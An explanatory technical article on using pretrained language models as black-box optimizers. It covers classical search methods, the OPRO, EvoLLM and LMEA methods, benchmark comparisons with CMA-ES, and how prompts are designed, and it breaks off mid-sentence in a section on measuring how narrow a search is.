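# Pretrained language models as general-purpose black-box optimizers

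## What does it mean to optimize a black box with a language model?

Black-box optimization is the search for the input that gives a function its best value when the function's formula and gradients are unavailable. The searcher can only choose an input, run the experiment or program that evaluates it, and record the resulting number. Engineers use black-box optimization to tune databases and machine-learning systems, and chemists use it to choose molecules. Since about 2023, researchers have tried using pretrained language models as the searcher. These models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a description of the task, the inputs tried so far and their scores, a model can write another input to try as text.

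The problem is to find a candidate x in a search space that maximizes the objective f(x). Minimizing f is the same problem with the sign flipped. A candidate may be a list of numbers, but *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also includes molecules, whole programs, and mixtures of numbers and categories. Even software whose code is fully open to inspection becomes a black box in practice once it is "easier to experiment with than to understand" (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, *Google Vizier*, 2017).

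*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, by Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues at Google, describes a 2017 attempt to improve the chocolate-chip cookie. On the first day, the team could adjust six parts of the recipe, including total sugar (150 to 500 grams), salt (none to half a teaspoon) and the type of chip (dark, milk or white), while flour, butter and egg stayed fixed. To evaluate a recipe, they baked a batch, served it to colleagues and averaged their ratings. No known formula links sugar to ratings, and each new rating requires baking another batch. After 144 experiments, the best recipes in Pittsburgh contained cayenne pepper, and the best in California had much less sugar.

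All the methods below run the same loop. The method proposes a candidate, the experimenter evaluates it, the candidate and its score are added to the history, and the method uses that history to make its next proposal. The loop ends when the method reaches its evaluation budget, the maximum number of evaluations allowed. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) puts the typical budget at a few hundred evaluations at most, because each one may take hours, cost money or try a human subject's patience.

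A method is judged at any moment by its best-so-far score, the best value among all candidates tried up to then. Four cookies with ratings of 4, 6, 5 and 7 give best-so-far scores of 4, 6, 6 and 7. A plot of this score against the number of evaluations shows how fast a method improves and how good its final score is. Chen and colleagues include both in their benchmark, where 70% of a method's mark is its average best-so-far quality over the run and 30% is the quality at the end.

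### How classical methods choose the next candidate

Random search draws each candidate independently and uniformly from the search space, without using earlier results. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed why this can work better than grid search. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three values of each parameter, whereas nine random trials test nine. This matters when one parameter has a large effect and the other almost none. When tuning neural networks, they found that only a few parameters really mattered for most data sets. In a space of 32 parameters, random search matched a careful mix of manual and grid search on four of seven data sets and beat it on one.

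Bayesian optimization spends computation to save evaluations. It fits a surrogate model, a cheap predictor of the objective, to the history. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown values of the function at any set of inputs as jointly normal. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs correlate, and the correlation weakens as the inputs move apart. Conditioning on the history by Bayes' rule then gives every untried candidate x a predicted mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Without measurement noise the deviation is zero at candidates already tested and grows with distance from them. An acquisition function turns the two numbers into one, and the method evaluates the candidate for which that number is highest. The upper confidence bound is the easiest to read:

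α(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

The constant κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose one recipe has a predicted rating of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a predicted rating of 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. With κ = 1, the bounds are 5.2 and 5.4, so the bakers try the second, more uncertain recipe. With κ = 0.25, the bounds are 5.05 and 4.8, so they try the first. The most common acquisition function, according to Frazier, is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) confirms that Gaussian processes remain the usual surrogate. Frazier considers Bayesian optimization best suited to continuous problems with fewer than 20 dimensions.

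Whereas a Gaussian process models the score given the configuration, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models the configurations given that their scores were good or bad (*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, 2024). TPE sorts the history by score and splits it into two groups, for example the best 15% and the rest. It then fits a smooth probability density to each group by placing a small bump on every configuration, which gives l(x) for the better group and g(x) for the worse. TPE draws several candidates from l and evaluates the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x), which is the most typical of good results relative to bad ones. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, points out that this ranks candidates by the probability of improvement rather than its size, which keeps the search close to known good results. "Tree" refers to parameters that exist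 only when others take certain values, such as the dropout rate of a third layer in a network that may have only two. The widely used tuning packages Hyperopt and Optuna both include TPE.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, works without a surrogate. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the search space, with a mean m, a step size s and a covariance matrix C, and in every generation draws a population of candidates from it:

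x ~ m + s·N(0, C)

After evaluating the population, CMA-ES ranks the candidates and moves the mean to a weighted average of roughly the top half, with more weight on higher ranks. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the aim of the covariance update as matching the contour lines of the objective, so that the distribution stretches along a long narrow valley if the function has one. The step size widens or narrows the whole distribution. These updates make CMA-ES robust on rugged functions and on functions whose variables interact.

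### Updated parameters and updated context

A language model has no such search state. Its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during an optimization run, so it can learn during the run only through in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this ability in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They put an instruction and some worked examples into the prompt and let the model continue the text. On a task such as removing random symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, although the weights stayed fixed. A history of candidates and their scores can be put in the prompt in the same way.

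Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, express the difference from classical methods formally. Let θₖ stand for a method's parameters at step k and cₖ for its context, the record of candidates and results. An optimizer is then a rule q that produces the next candidate:

xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ, cₖ)

A classical method folds each result y into its parameters through an update rule U and keeps no separate context:

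xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ), θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

In Bayesian optimization θₖ describes the surrogate; in CMA-ES it is the mean, step size and covariance. With a language model θ stays constant, and the software around the model, π, adds the result to the prompt:

xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ), cₖ₊₁ = π(cₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

Redko and colleagues call the frozen parameters θ the model's prior knowledge, meaning everything it learned in training before seeing any results from the current task. They conclude that a language model can guess well with little feedback but cannot change how it interprets that feedback, while a classical method adapts to any task but starts from scratch each time.

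The contrast fits some classical optimizers better than others. CMA-ES fits it well because it compresses its past into a distribution. But a Gaussian process, like a language model, uses the full list of past inputs and scores to make predictions, and TPE rebuilds both of its densities from the history at every step. A Gaussian process also starts with some prior knowledge, since somebody chooses its kernel and may add a trend that they expect the objective to follow. The remaining difference is the rule each method uses to interpret the history. A Gaussian process applies Bayes' theorem with assumptions that anyone can inspect, and users commonly refit the kernel's parameters to the data. A language model applies whatever rule it learned in training, with no guarantee that it gives a surprising score the proper weight.

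Examples in a prompt change how a language model processes what follows, even though its weights stay fixed. *Learning without training* (2025) proves, for a simplified version of the transformer blocks that make up a language model, that adding context has the same effect on a block's output as a particular change to its weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to later blocks and more realistic ones, and checks it on small linear-regression tasks. The theorem holds for any prompt, though, and even for untrained weights, so it cannot establish that the change in processing amounts to useful learning. Experiments have to test that, and those by Redko and colleagues include functions that the model is given no description of.

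### Three roles for the model

The language model's most direct role is to write candidates. The prompt contains the task and the history, and the reply contains the next point, configuration or molecule to try. When the model does this without running code, the method is called direct proposal.

A model can also serve as the surrogate. Given the history and an untried candidate, it estimates that candidate's score. Something else, such as an acquisition function, then chooses which candidate to try.

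The model's remaining role is to rewrite prompts. Each candidate is an instruction for a language model, and its score might be the share of test questions that a model answers correctly when it follows the instruction. The optimizing model works from a meta-prompt that contains earlier instructions and their scores, as in the early method OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). Formally, the model is again writing candidates, but the search space consists of sentences, and it is far from obvious what a kernel or a covariance matrix should measure there.

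In these roles, the model can control more or less of the search. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 152 papers in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* and found models used as the entire optimizer, as a component inside a classical algorithm, and as the designer or selector of algorithms. In the arrangement that Chen and colleagues call agentic, the model chooses before each evaluation whether to analyse the history, write code, use a classical optimizer or submit a candidate directly.

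### What "zero-shot" means

Brown and colleagues define a zero-shot prompt as one with an instruction and no worked examples. By that definition, a language model would stop being a zero-shot optimizer once its prompt contained a scored attempt. They also note a looser usage, in which a method is zero-shot if it makes no gradient updates, whatever the prompt contains, and warn that this makes the word ambiguous. Zero-shot optimization follows the looser usage. The model's weights have not been trained for the task, but the prompt may contain the whole history of scored attempts.

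The same label is also used for a very different kind of model. *ZeroShotOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 200 million parameters on records of optimization runs. The runs came from applying 12 variants of Bayesian optimization to each of 1.6 million artificial functions for 50 evaluations. The network was trained to continue the roughly 20 million resulting trajectories in the manner of the most successful ones. It is zero-shot in that it can work on functions it was not trained on, but it has had extensive training in optimization. It handles only continuous problems of 2 to 20 dimensions and does not use the names or meanings of the variables. A general language model has been trained on a great deal of text about chemistry, software and optimization itself, but has had no comparable training in choosing the next point. Success with one kind of model is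 therefore weak evidence about the other.

### What a fair test requires

A best-so-far score means little without the number of evaluations used to reach it, since even random search improves with more tries. Chen and colleagues therefore give all methods the same starting observations and the same number of evaluations on each task. Only evaluations of the objective count towards the limit; model calls, code and tool use do not. This is reasonable when an evaluation takes a day in the laboratory, but harder to defend when it takes a second, and compute time is then the better limit. Other methods can be slow too. On two-dimensional problems, Meindl and colleagues measured about 31 seconds per evaluation for a leading Gaussian-process method, against 0.4 seconds for their trained network.

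Giving every method the same number of evaluations can still favour some methods over others. CMA-ES ranked 15th of 16 methods on Meindl and colleagues' artificial functions with 50 evaluations, but evolution strategies often need thousands to converge, so the ranking doesn't show how the methods would compare in longer runs.

Tests also need to be repeated, because chance affects the starting points, the random draws of CMA-ES and TPE, and the sampling of a language model's replies. Bergstra and Bengio ran 256 random trials and regrouped them as 32 experiments of eight trials each, which let them plot how much the best of eight varies by luck alone. Repeated runs also show when a small lead could be due to chance. ZeroShotOpt ranked first on a collection of standard test functions with a score of 0.881, against 0.878 for its nearest rivals, but the standard deviations over five repeats ranged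 from 0.003 to 0.006, so the result is close to a tie.

Comparisons should include random search because it shows what the same budget can achieve without any intelligence in the search. This baseline varies by task. On the 0-to-1 scale used by Chen and colleagues, random search scored 0.273 in hyperparameter tuning and 0.106 in chip placement, so a score of 0.3 would be a small improvement over random search in the first task and a large one in the second. The baseline also helps in judging whether a language model is learning, because a rising best-so-far curve can look like learning but random search produces one too. Beating random search still doesn't prove that a model uses its feedback, since good guesses from prior knowledge would also beat it. To test whether the model uses feedback, an experimenter can shuffle the scores among the candidates in the history and see whether its proposals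 get worse.

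## How does a language model turn scored attempts into a new candidate?

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software draws one. The prompt presents the earlier attempts and their scores in a form that makes a better candidate a likely continuation. This takes the place of a programmed rule for turning old candidates into a new one.

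Yang, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a general method, which they named OPRO, in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). They first tried it on small numerical and route-planning problems, but used it mainly to find better prompts.

### The OPRO loop

A run starts from a few random candidates and their scores. At each step, the software assembles a meta-prompt containing a description of the problem, the best candidates so far with their scores, and instructions for what to write. In the numerical tests, the instructions were to give a pair of numbers that differed from all earlier pairs and had a lower function value, to use a fixed format, and not to write code. Yang and colleagues left the function's formula out of the prompt because the models could often calculate the solution from it without any search.

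The software shows the model only the 20 best candidate-score pairs, sorted from worst to best so that the strongest candidates are closest to where the model starts writing. It sends the same meta-prompt eight times, which yields at most eight new candidates, then evaluates them and adds the results to the history. Sampling several candidates guards against a weakness of in-context learning. A few poor candidates in the prompt can make a reply much worse, especially early in a run, when most candidates in the history are poor.

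The eight replies differ because the software draws tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the probability of drawing it at temperature T is

pᵢ ∝ exp(zᵢ/T)

Suppose one digit's raw score is 1 higher than another's. At a temperature of 1, the first digit is 2.7 times as likely as the second. At 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at 2 only 1.6 times. OPRO uses a temperature of 1. When Yang and colleagues optimized prompts at lower temperatures, the search often stayed on the same candidate for tens of steps, and at higher ones the replies more often made no use of the history. Temperature is therefore a little like the step size in CMA-ES, but it changes the odds of tokens regardless of how far they move the candidate, and changing the first digit of 3.72 moves it much further than changing the last.

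The loop ends when the model no longer finds better candidates or when the run reaches its maximum number of steps.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, not a model's output. An experimenter wants to minimize

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 3.7)² + (x₂ + 1.2)²

The lowest value is 0, at (3.7, −1.2), but the prompt contains only four points and their scores:

```
Find the lowest value of an unknown function of x1 and x2.
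Both variables must lie between -10 and 10.

Points tried so far, from worst to best:
x1 = 0, x2 = 0      score 15.13
x1 = 4, x2 = -3     score 3.33
x1 = 5, x2 = 0      score 3.13
x1 = 2, x2 = -1     score 2.93

Propose one untried point that should score below 2.93.
Answer in JSON: {"x1": number, "x2": number}
```

JSON is a simple text format that programs can read reliably. In 2026, Redko and colleagues used a similar prompt for two-variable functions, but they also included the trial number and the best score so far.

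A sensible reply would be (4, −1). The last three points have almost equal scores and surround a small region, which suggests the lowest point is between them. Their average is (3.67, −1.33), which rounds to (4, −1). The remaining point fits this guess. With x₂ at 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 5 cut the score from 15.13 to 3.13, so the best x₁ is probably well above 0. The new point scores 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13.

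A model that reasons at length before answering could do better still. If it assumed that the score was the squared distance to some lowest point (a, b), plus perhaps a constant, then the score at (0, 0) would exceed the score at (5, 0) by 10a − 25. The actual difference is 12, so a = 3.7, and a similar calculation gives b = −1.2. The assumption is true here, but four scores also fit many other functions, since even a general quadratic in two variables has six coefficients.

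The sorted list can also be misleading, because its points are in order of score and aren't steps along a path. The last two points are (5, 0) and (2, −1). Continuing in that direction leads to (−1, −2), which scores 22.73, worse than anything tried so far.

In the next round, (4, −1) goes to the bottom of the list. If the model wrote only whole numbers, the search would be over, because no other whole-number point scores lower. The model has to start using decimals to get closer to (3.7, −1.2).

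### What OPRO achieved on numbers and routes

Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with linear regression. They picked a slope w and an intercept b, generated 50 data points from the line y = wx + b with a little noise, and asked models to recover w and b. The score was the sum of squared errors. Each run began with five random pairs between 10 and 20, and the team repeated each of seven settings five times with three models: Google's text-bison and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

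When the true pair was (15, 14), inside the starting region, GPT-4 found it after an average of 4.0 steps and 17.2 distinct pairs. For the distant pair (36, −1), it needed 50.4 steps and 116.4 distinct pairs. Text-bison took the fewest steps in five of the seven settings, but GPT-4 tried the fewest distinct pairs in all seven, which makes it the better choice when evaluations are limited. GPT-4 also repeated many pairs. With eight replies per step, it gave about 400 replies in the search for the distant pair, and fewer than a third of them were new pairs.

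Yang and colleagues compared these numbers only with exhaustive search, which is a weak baseline. The sum of squared errors is a quadratic function of w and b, so six well-placed evaluations determine it, and a method that assumed a quadratic could go straight to the minimum. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models of 2023 searched efficiently, but it does show that they could use earlier scores to find lower ones. GPT-4, for example, was the most likely of the three to propose (8, 4) after a history in which (8, 7), (8, 6) and (8, 5) had given steadily lower values.

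Some runs got stuck at points that weren't even local minima. This happened when, for instance, the best pairs so far all had w too small and b too large. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one of them can make the fit worse, and the models often changed only one. A curved valley caused similar trouble. Yang and colleagues tried the Rosenbrock function

f(x, y) = (20 − x)² + (y − x²)²

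with starting points between 10 and 20. The point (15, 15) scores 44,125 and (0, 0) scores 400, so shrinking both numbers towards zero looks like excellent progress. The minimum, however, is at (20, 400), and the way there follows the curve y = x². From (0, 0), a move to (5, 25) lowers the score to 225, while a move to (5, 5) raises it to 625. The search often stopped near (0, 0).

In the travelling-salesman problem, a candidate is an order in which to visit a set of cities, and the aim is the shortest round trip. Yang and colleagues started OPRO from five random routes and compared it with two simple rules. Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited city. Farthest insertion builds a route by repeatedly adding the city that would lengthen it most even in its best position, and puts the city in that position. The table gives the average percentage by which each method's route exceeded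 the length of the shortest one, over five problems of each size.

| Cities | Nearest neighbour | Farthest insertion | text-bison | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 30.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 19.7 | 9.8 | 219.8 | 133.0 | 11.0 |

With ten cities, GPT-4 needed an average of 9.6 steps, or at most about 77 of the 181,440 possible routes. With 20 or more cities, the farthest insertion heuristic beat every model. These results are weaker evidence of learning from scores than the regression results, because the prompt listed every city's coordinates and a model could use them to plan a short route while ignoring the history.

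### Asking for a search mean

EvoLLM, the method in *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024), gets most of its randomness from outside the language model. It samples candidates from a Gaussian distribution, as CMA-ES does, and uses the language model only to write the distribution's new mean.

The prompt consists almost entirely of numbers. The software divides each variable's range into equal bins and replaces each value with its bin number. With 1,000 bins between −3 and 3, the point (−0.619, 0.233) becomes 397, 539. Each line before the final one describes one of the five most recent generations, with a score, the best candidate up to that point and several other good ones. These lines run from worst to best. The final line contains only a target score, better than any so far, and the model continues it with the bin numbers of a candidate that might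 reach that target. The software converts these numbers back into a mean and adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.2 to create the next population. Random search supplies the first four generations.

On four standard test functions with three or five variables, EvoLLM could beat random search and Gaussian hill climbing, which adds noise to the best point and keeps any improvement. In runs of fewer than ten generations, it beat all the baselines on all the tasks. Larger models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, tended to do worse than smaller ones. For problems with more variables, Lange and colleagues split the variables into blocks and queried the model separately for each block. This did not clearly hurt performance with ten variables, and it let them tune the 16 to 40 weights of small neural networks for two simple control tasks. Having the model also set the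 spread of each variable did not significantly improve results. EvoLLM thus lacks the part of CMA-ES that adapts the search distribution to the shape of the function.

A published sample run of EvoLLM on a two-variable, bowl-shaped function shows how little the model may contribute. After the random start, every mean the model returned was a copy of the best candidate so far, which was on the last line of its prompt. All the progress came from the noise that the software added around that point, as in hill climbing. EvoLLM beat hill climbing in the wider tests, so the model may have contributed more in other runs, or the fixed noise level may have suited those functions.

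### Asking for crossover and mutation

Evolutionary algorithms usually create candidates in two ways. Crossover combines parts of two existing candidates, the parents, and mutation makes a small random change. Programmers normally write new versions of these operations for each kind of problem, because carelessly combining two routes, for example, can produce one that visits one city twice and leaves out another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 for these operations in *Large Language Models as Evolutionary Optimizers*. In their method, LMEA, the prompt contains a population of 16 routes with their lengths and instructions to choose parents, cross them and mutate the result, but no explanation of how to do so. The model writes the parents and the new routes between tags, and the software keeps the best 16 of the old and new routes. If 20 generations pass without improvement, the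 software raises the model's temperature by 0.1.

Liu and colleagues allowed 250 generations, or 4,000 routes, per problem. LMEA found the shortest route on all ten problems with 10 cities and eight of ten with 15 cities, while OPRO found it on all ten and two of ten, respectively. On one set of problems with 20 cities, LMEA's routes were on average 3.9% too long and OPRO's 26.3%. Part of this advantage came from changing the temperature, since LMEA's routes were 11.8% too long when it was fixed. The rest may be due to the instructions on crossover and mutation, but the set-up clearly matters as well, since Yang and colleagues measured only 4.4% for OPRO with GPT-3.5 on other 20-city problems. LMEA also scaled badly. With 25 cities, its routes were 10% to 19% too long, against about 2% for a simple rule that inserts cities in random order. A full run on a small problem took around half a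 day.

LMEA raises the temperature to produce more varied routes, but newer evidence suggests that variety alone isn't enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, recorded evolutionary searches by 15 models on eight tasks. The strong optimizers made frequent small improvements and gradually narrowed their search. The novelty of a model's candidates didn't predict its final result, and it helped only while the search stayed close to good regions.

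### Digits and order

The number of digits limits precision. With 1,000 bins between −3 and 3, the nearest available value can be 0.003 away from the best one, which is harmless on a smooth, bowl-shaped function but could matter in a very narrow valley. Many models store whole numbers up to about 1,000 as a single token but split long decimals into several, and the number of tokens varies between values, so extra digits make the pattern across lines harder to continue. Lange and colleagues found that performance on a simple bowl improved up to 1,000 bins and fell at 10,000. The version of OPRO in MetaBox, a toolkit for testing optimizers, writes five decimals by default.

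Scores also need enough digits. Near the optimum, candidates' scores differ very little, and if rounding removes those differences, the model can't use the scores to rank the candidates. In the worked example, one decimal place would be enough to rank (4, −1) above the earlier points. But (3.7, −1.2) and (3.67, −1.33), which score 0 and about 0.02, would both round to 0.0.

The prompt usually lists past candidates from worst to best. Language models tend to give extra weight to text near the end of the prompt, and a list of improving scores makes a further improvement the natural continuation. Yang and colleagues and Lange and colleagues got worse results with random order. However, a sorted list doesn't show when each candidate was tried, so the model can't infer from it whether the latest change of direction helped. A step number beside each candidate would restore that information while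 adding little text to the prompt.

### How much history to show

Keeping only the best candidates saves space and keeps poor examples away from the end of the prompt, but it also removes evidence about where not to look. If the 20 best pairs all share the same w, the prompt doesn't show how other values of w perform. Yang and colleagues found that a longer history made the model less likely to get stuck this way. MetaBox shows up to 100 pairs. Long runs eventually require choosing which pairs to keep, and a language model can do this. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), a model chose which 64 or 128 observations to keep at each step. On one task, Coercivity, this worked about as well as the standard procedure, but the runs were too short to judge the method beyond about 300 iterations.

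Another option is to keep one conversation going, so that the prompt contains the model's earlier reasoning as well as the scores. In 2024, Guo, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model*, did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and deleted the oldest parts once the text exceeded the models' limit. That limit has since grown, and Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, compared a continuing conversation with a fresh prompt at every step. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a budget of 120 evaluations, one at a time, on a standard test function with six variables. On average, its best value ended 0.33 short of the optimum with fresh prompts and 0.000002 short with a continuing conversation. The model sometimes recognized such textbook functions from their values, so part of this gain may come from keeping a correct guess about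 the function in the conversation. The benefit could be smaller for an unfamiliar objective.

### How many candidates per step

Larger batches make sense when evaluations can run in parallel, as on a laboratory plate with many wells. They also offer some protection against a single bad reply. But with a fixed number of evaluations, larger batches mean fewer rounds, and the model must propose each candidate without the results of the others in its batch.

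The best batch size seems to depend on the model and the task. When Yang and colleagues optimized prompts with batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates and the same total number of evaluations, eight worked best overall. Hu and colleagues found that batching worsened Opus 5's results. On a three-variable function that they disguised by stretching, flipping and reordering its inputs, the average final gap was 0.000001 with one candidate per step, 0.0046 with two and 0.011 with four. Batching did not worsen the results of Bayesian optimization in this way. A plausible explanation is that the models of 2023 needed several tries to produce one good candidate, whereas a newer model loses more when feedback is delayed.

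Software can also sample several candidates and evaluate only the most promising one, which requires extra model calls but no extra evaluations. *SemanticOpt* (2025) trains a model for optimization and chooses among its candidates by weighing each one's predicted improvement against its predicted chance of failing. On two tasks, sampling two candidates per step gave about the same results as sampling one, and sampling four gave worse results than sampling two. On a third task, where failures were a risk, sampling two gave much better results than sampling one.

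### Checking the reply

A reply may not contain a candidate at all. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the regression experiment with Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model. The reply printed in the paper contains a complaint that gradient descent wasn't working and a request for help finding a better pair. Software therefore has to check that the reply is readable, that every variable is present and within its bounds, and that a route visits each city exactly once. Some methods prevent certain errors. *PAIR* (2025), a successor to LMEA in which the model selects which parents to pair, uses only crossover operations that produce valid routes from valid parents.

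Telling a model not to repeat candidates isn't enough, so repeats need a separate check. Yang and colleagues saw replies in which a promise of a new pair was followed by an old one. Repeats almost disappeared when the model compared the new pair with each earlier one in its reply, but a program can make that comparison faster and without mistakes. The program should check the complete history, since the model may repeat a candidate that is no longer in the prompt. If the objective is noisy, an occasional repeat can be worthwhile, but the software should plan it.

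The models also generated false scores, such as a function value of 15 at (5, 3). Only scores from the real evaluation should enter the history, or later proposals will be based on false data.

When a reply fails a check, the software can ask again or use a substitute. As its substitute, EvoLLM samples around the best candidate so far, which is a reasonable search method on its own. If substitutions are frequent, they may account for much of a good result, so experimenters should record how often they occur.

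## How well does it search functions whose variables have no meaning?

When a prompt lists the coordinates of cities or names a learning rate, a language model can use prior knowledge to guess well before it sees any scores. Most of that knowledge is useless if the variables are just x and y and the prompt doesn't describe the function, so the result depends on how the model uses the points already tried and their scores. Tests on such functions therefore come closest to measuring how well the model searches. They also suit classical optimizers, which never use variable names.

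### The first systematic tests

*Exploring the True Potential* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a loop much like OPRO's. GPT-4 did best. Its routes for the travelling-salesman problem were the shortest possible with 10 cities and on average 0.3% too long with 15, 0.9% with 20, 3.4% with 25 and 11.0% with 30. GPT-3.5 could not complete the 30-city problem, and Gemini Pro could not complete the 25-city one, because both used up the 100 retries allowed for invalid routes.

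The prompts for these problems included a map, in the form of the cities' coordinates. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues put random coordinates in the prompt but still scored the routes by the true distances, and GPT-4's results were much worse. Shifting all the cities by the same amount, which leaves the map intact, did not have this effect. Much of GPT-4's success with routes thus came from using the map. The rest of the study shows how it and two other models performed without one.

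Many textbook functions have their minimum at (0, 0). The simplest is the sphere function, which adds up the squares of the variables:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂²

When a function's minimum is at zero in every variable, a model that tends to write zeros can solve it without searching. Huang and colleagues saw this tendency so often that they moved the minimum in several of their tests, including four functions where they shifted it by up to 2 in each variable. GPT-4 came close to the optimum on all four without a shift, but even a small shift could make it miss. Gemini Pro was less accurate on the unshifted functions, but shifting them affected it less. Conventional optimizers usually perform the same wherever the minimum is. Because this isn't true of language models, their scores on unshifted textbook functions are weak evidence of how well they search.

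As in the tests by Lange and colleagues, more digits sometimes made the results worse. The proposals also changed when the same past solutions appeared in a different order, especially with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

Adding variables worsened the results even on the sphere function, where each variable can be minimized separately. With 16 variables, none of the three models found the minimum within 100 rounds. GPT-3.5's result was more than ten times worse with 64 variables than with 16, and it failed completely with 128. GPT-4 could handle 128 variables, but larger problems did not fit in its prompt.

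Huang and colleagues gave the models 16 good points on a two-variable sphere function and sent the same prompt 1,000 times to see which points they would propose next. Gemini Pro's proposals were spread fairly evenly, with some concentration near the good points. GPT-3.5's formed grids and diagonal lines unrelated to the function. GPT-4's clustered tightly around the good points, apart from some at (0, 0). This clustering was an early sign of greedy search, in which a method stays close to the best candidates found so far.

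The study compared the models' results with known optima rather than with the results of other optimizers given the same budget, and the models it tested are all now obsolete. In a 2025 survey of evolutionary optimization, Zhang and colleagues called for new evaluations of prompt-based methods with stronger models.

### Newer models against CMA-ES

Redko and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2026 with three models whose weights are public: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Every method had 50 evaluations per problem. At each step, the model received all earlier points and their losses, then proposed one new point.

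The problems came in four sets:

- 100 composed functions of two variables between 0 and 1. Each combines random powers, sines and cosines into an expression F(x, y), and the loss is its absolute value, |F(x, y)|.
- 100 physical problems with two hidden parameters, k and b, of a curve such as the swing of a pendulum or the charging of a capacitor. The loss is the typical distance between the proposed curve and the true one at 20 moments. The prompt mentions a physical system but doesn't say which one.
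- 48 two-variable problems from BBOB, a standard benchmark for black-box optimizers.
- 48 five-variable problems from the same benchmark.

Besides CMA-ES, the comparison included a tree search and Centaur, a hybrid in which the language model can override CMA-ES's proposals. In the tree search, a selection rule picks an earlier point, favouring those with good results and those it has rarely visited. The same language model is then given only the path that led to this point and proposes several continuations.

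The table shows on how many problems the plain language model did better or worse than each alternative, averaged over the three models.

| Problems | Against CMA-ES | Against the hybrid | Against tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed functions | 82–18 | 81–19 | 87–13 |
| Physical systems | 40–60 | 33–67 | 54–46 |
| BBOB, two variables | 26–22 | 23–25 | 29–19 |
| BBOB, five variables | 13–35 | 10–38 | 25–23 |

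If two methods were equally good, chance would typically shift the result on 48 problems by three or four wins from 24–24, so 26–22 is a tie and 13–35 is a clear defeat. The 40–60 result is less certain, although all three models lost on the physical problems, with 37, 42 and 40 wins. The larger DeepSeek model did no better on these problems than the smaller one, and it won only 16 of the 48 five-variable problems.

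The large win on the composed functions probably comes from how the problems were built. Redko and colleagues attribute it to the many local minima, which let a greedy search succeed in almost any region. The absolute value makes this even easier. F passes through zero wherever it changes sign, so the lowest possible loss usually lies along whole curves rather than at one point. With F(x, y) = x + y − 1, for example, every point on a diagonal line across the square minimizes the loss. A method only has to reach the nearest curve and then refine its position.

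On some of the physical problems, local refinement can lead away from the answer. One system is an alternating current with the formula k·sin(2πbt). Suppose the hidden values are k = 1 and b = 5, and ignore the small disturbance that Redko and colleagues add to the curves. With k correct, a guess of b = 3.8 gives a loss of about 0.9. A guess of b = 4.3 is closer to the truth, but its loss is about 1.1 because its waves are mostly out of step with the true ones. A search that takes small steps from 3.8 and keeps only improvements will not reach 5, so the optimizer has to try a point near 5 without guidance from nearby scores.

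Two models fell further behind CMA-ES when Redko and colleagues gave them more evaluations. DeepSeek-V3.2 won 12 of 48 problems after 50 evaluations, 8 after 75 and 5 after 100, while gpt-oss-120b won 11, 9 and 9. Results on the five-variable problems might have suggested that the models were still improving and only needed more time, because they found their best point at step 43 on average, compared with step 35 for CMA-ES.

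Win counts don't show how large the differences were, and both methods may have come very close to zero on the composed functions. The study also has no random-search baseline. Its results don't set a limit for all language models, since Claude Opus 5 came very close to the optimum of a disguised function in the tests by Hu and colleagues. Redko and colleagues also had their models write each point directly, whereas Chen and colleagues score both models that propose points directly and models that use tools.

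### Measuring how narrow the search is

Redko and colleagues describe the shape of each search with two numbers. The first, coverage, indicates how much of the search space the method has explored. It is calculated from the smallest ball that is centered on the average of all the points tried and contains them all. Coverage is the volume of that ball divided by the volume of the space. If the space is a square with sides of 1 and every point tried lies within 0.2 of the average, coverage is at most π × 0.2², or about 13%.

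Straightness is the distance between the first and last points divided by the total length of the path:

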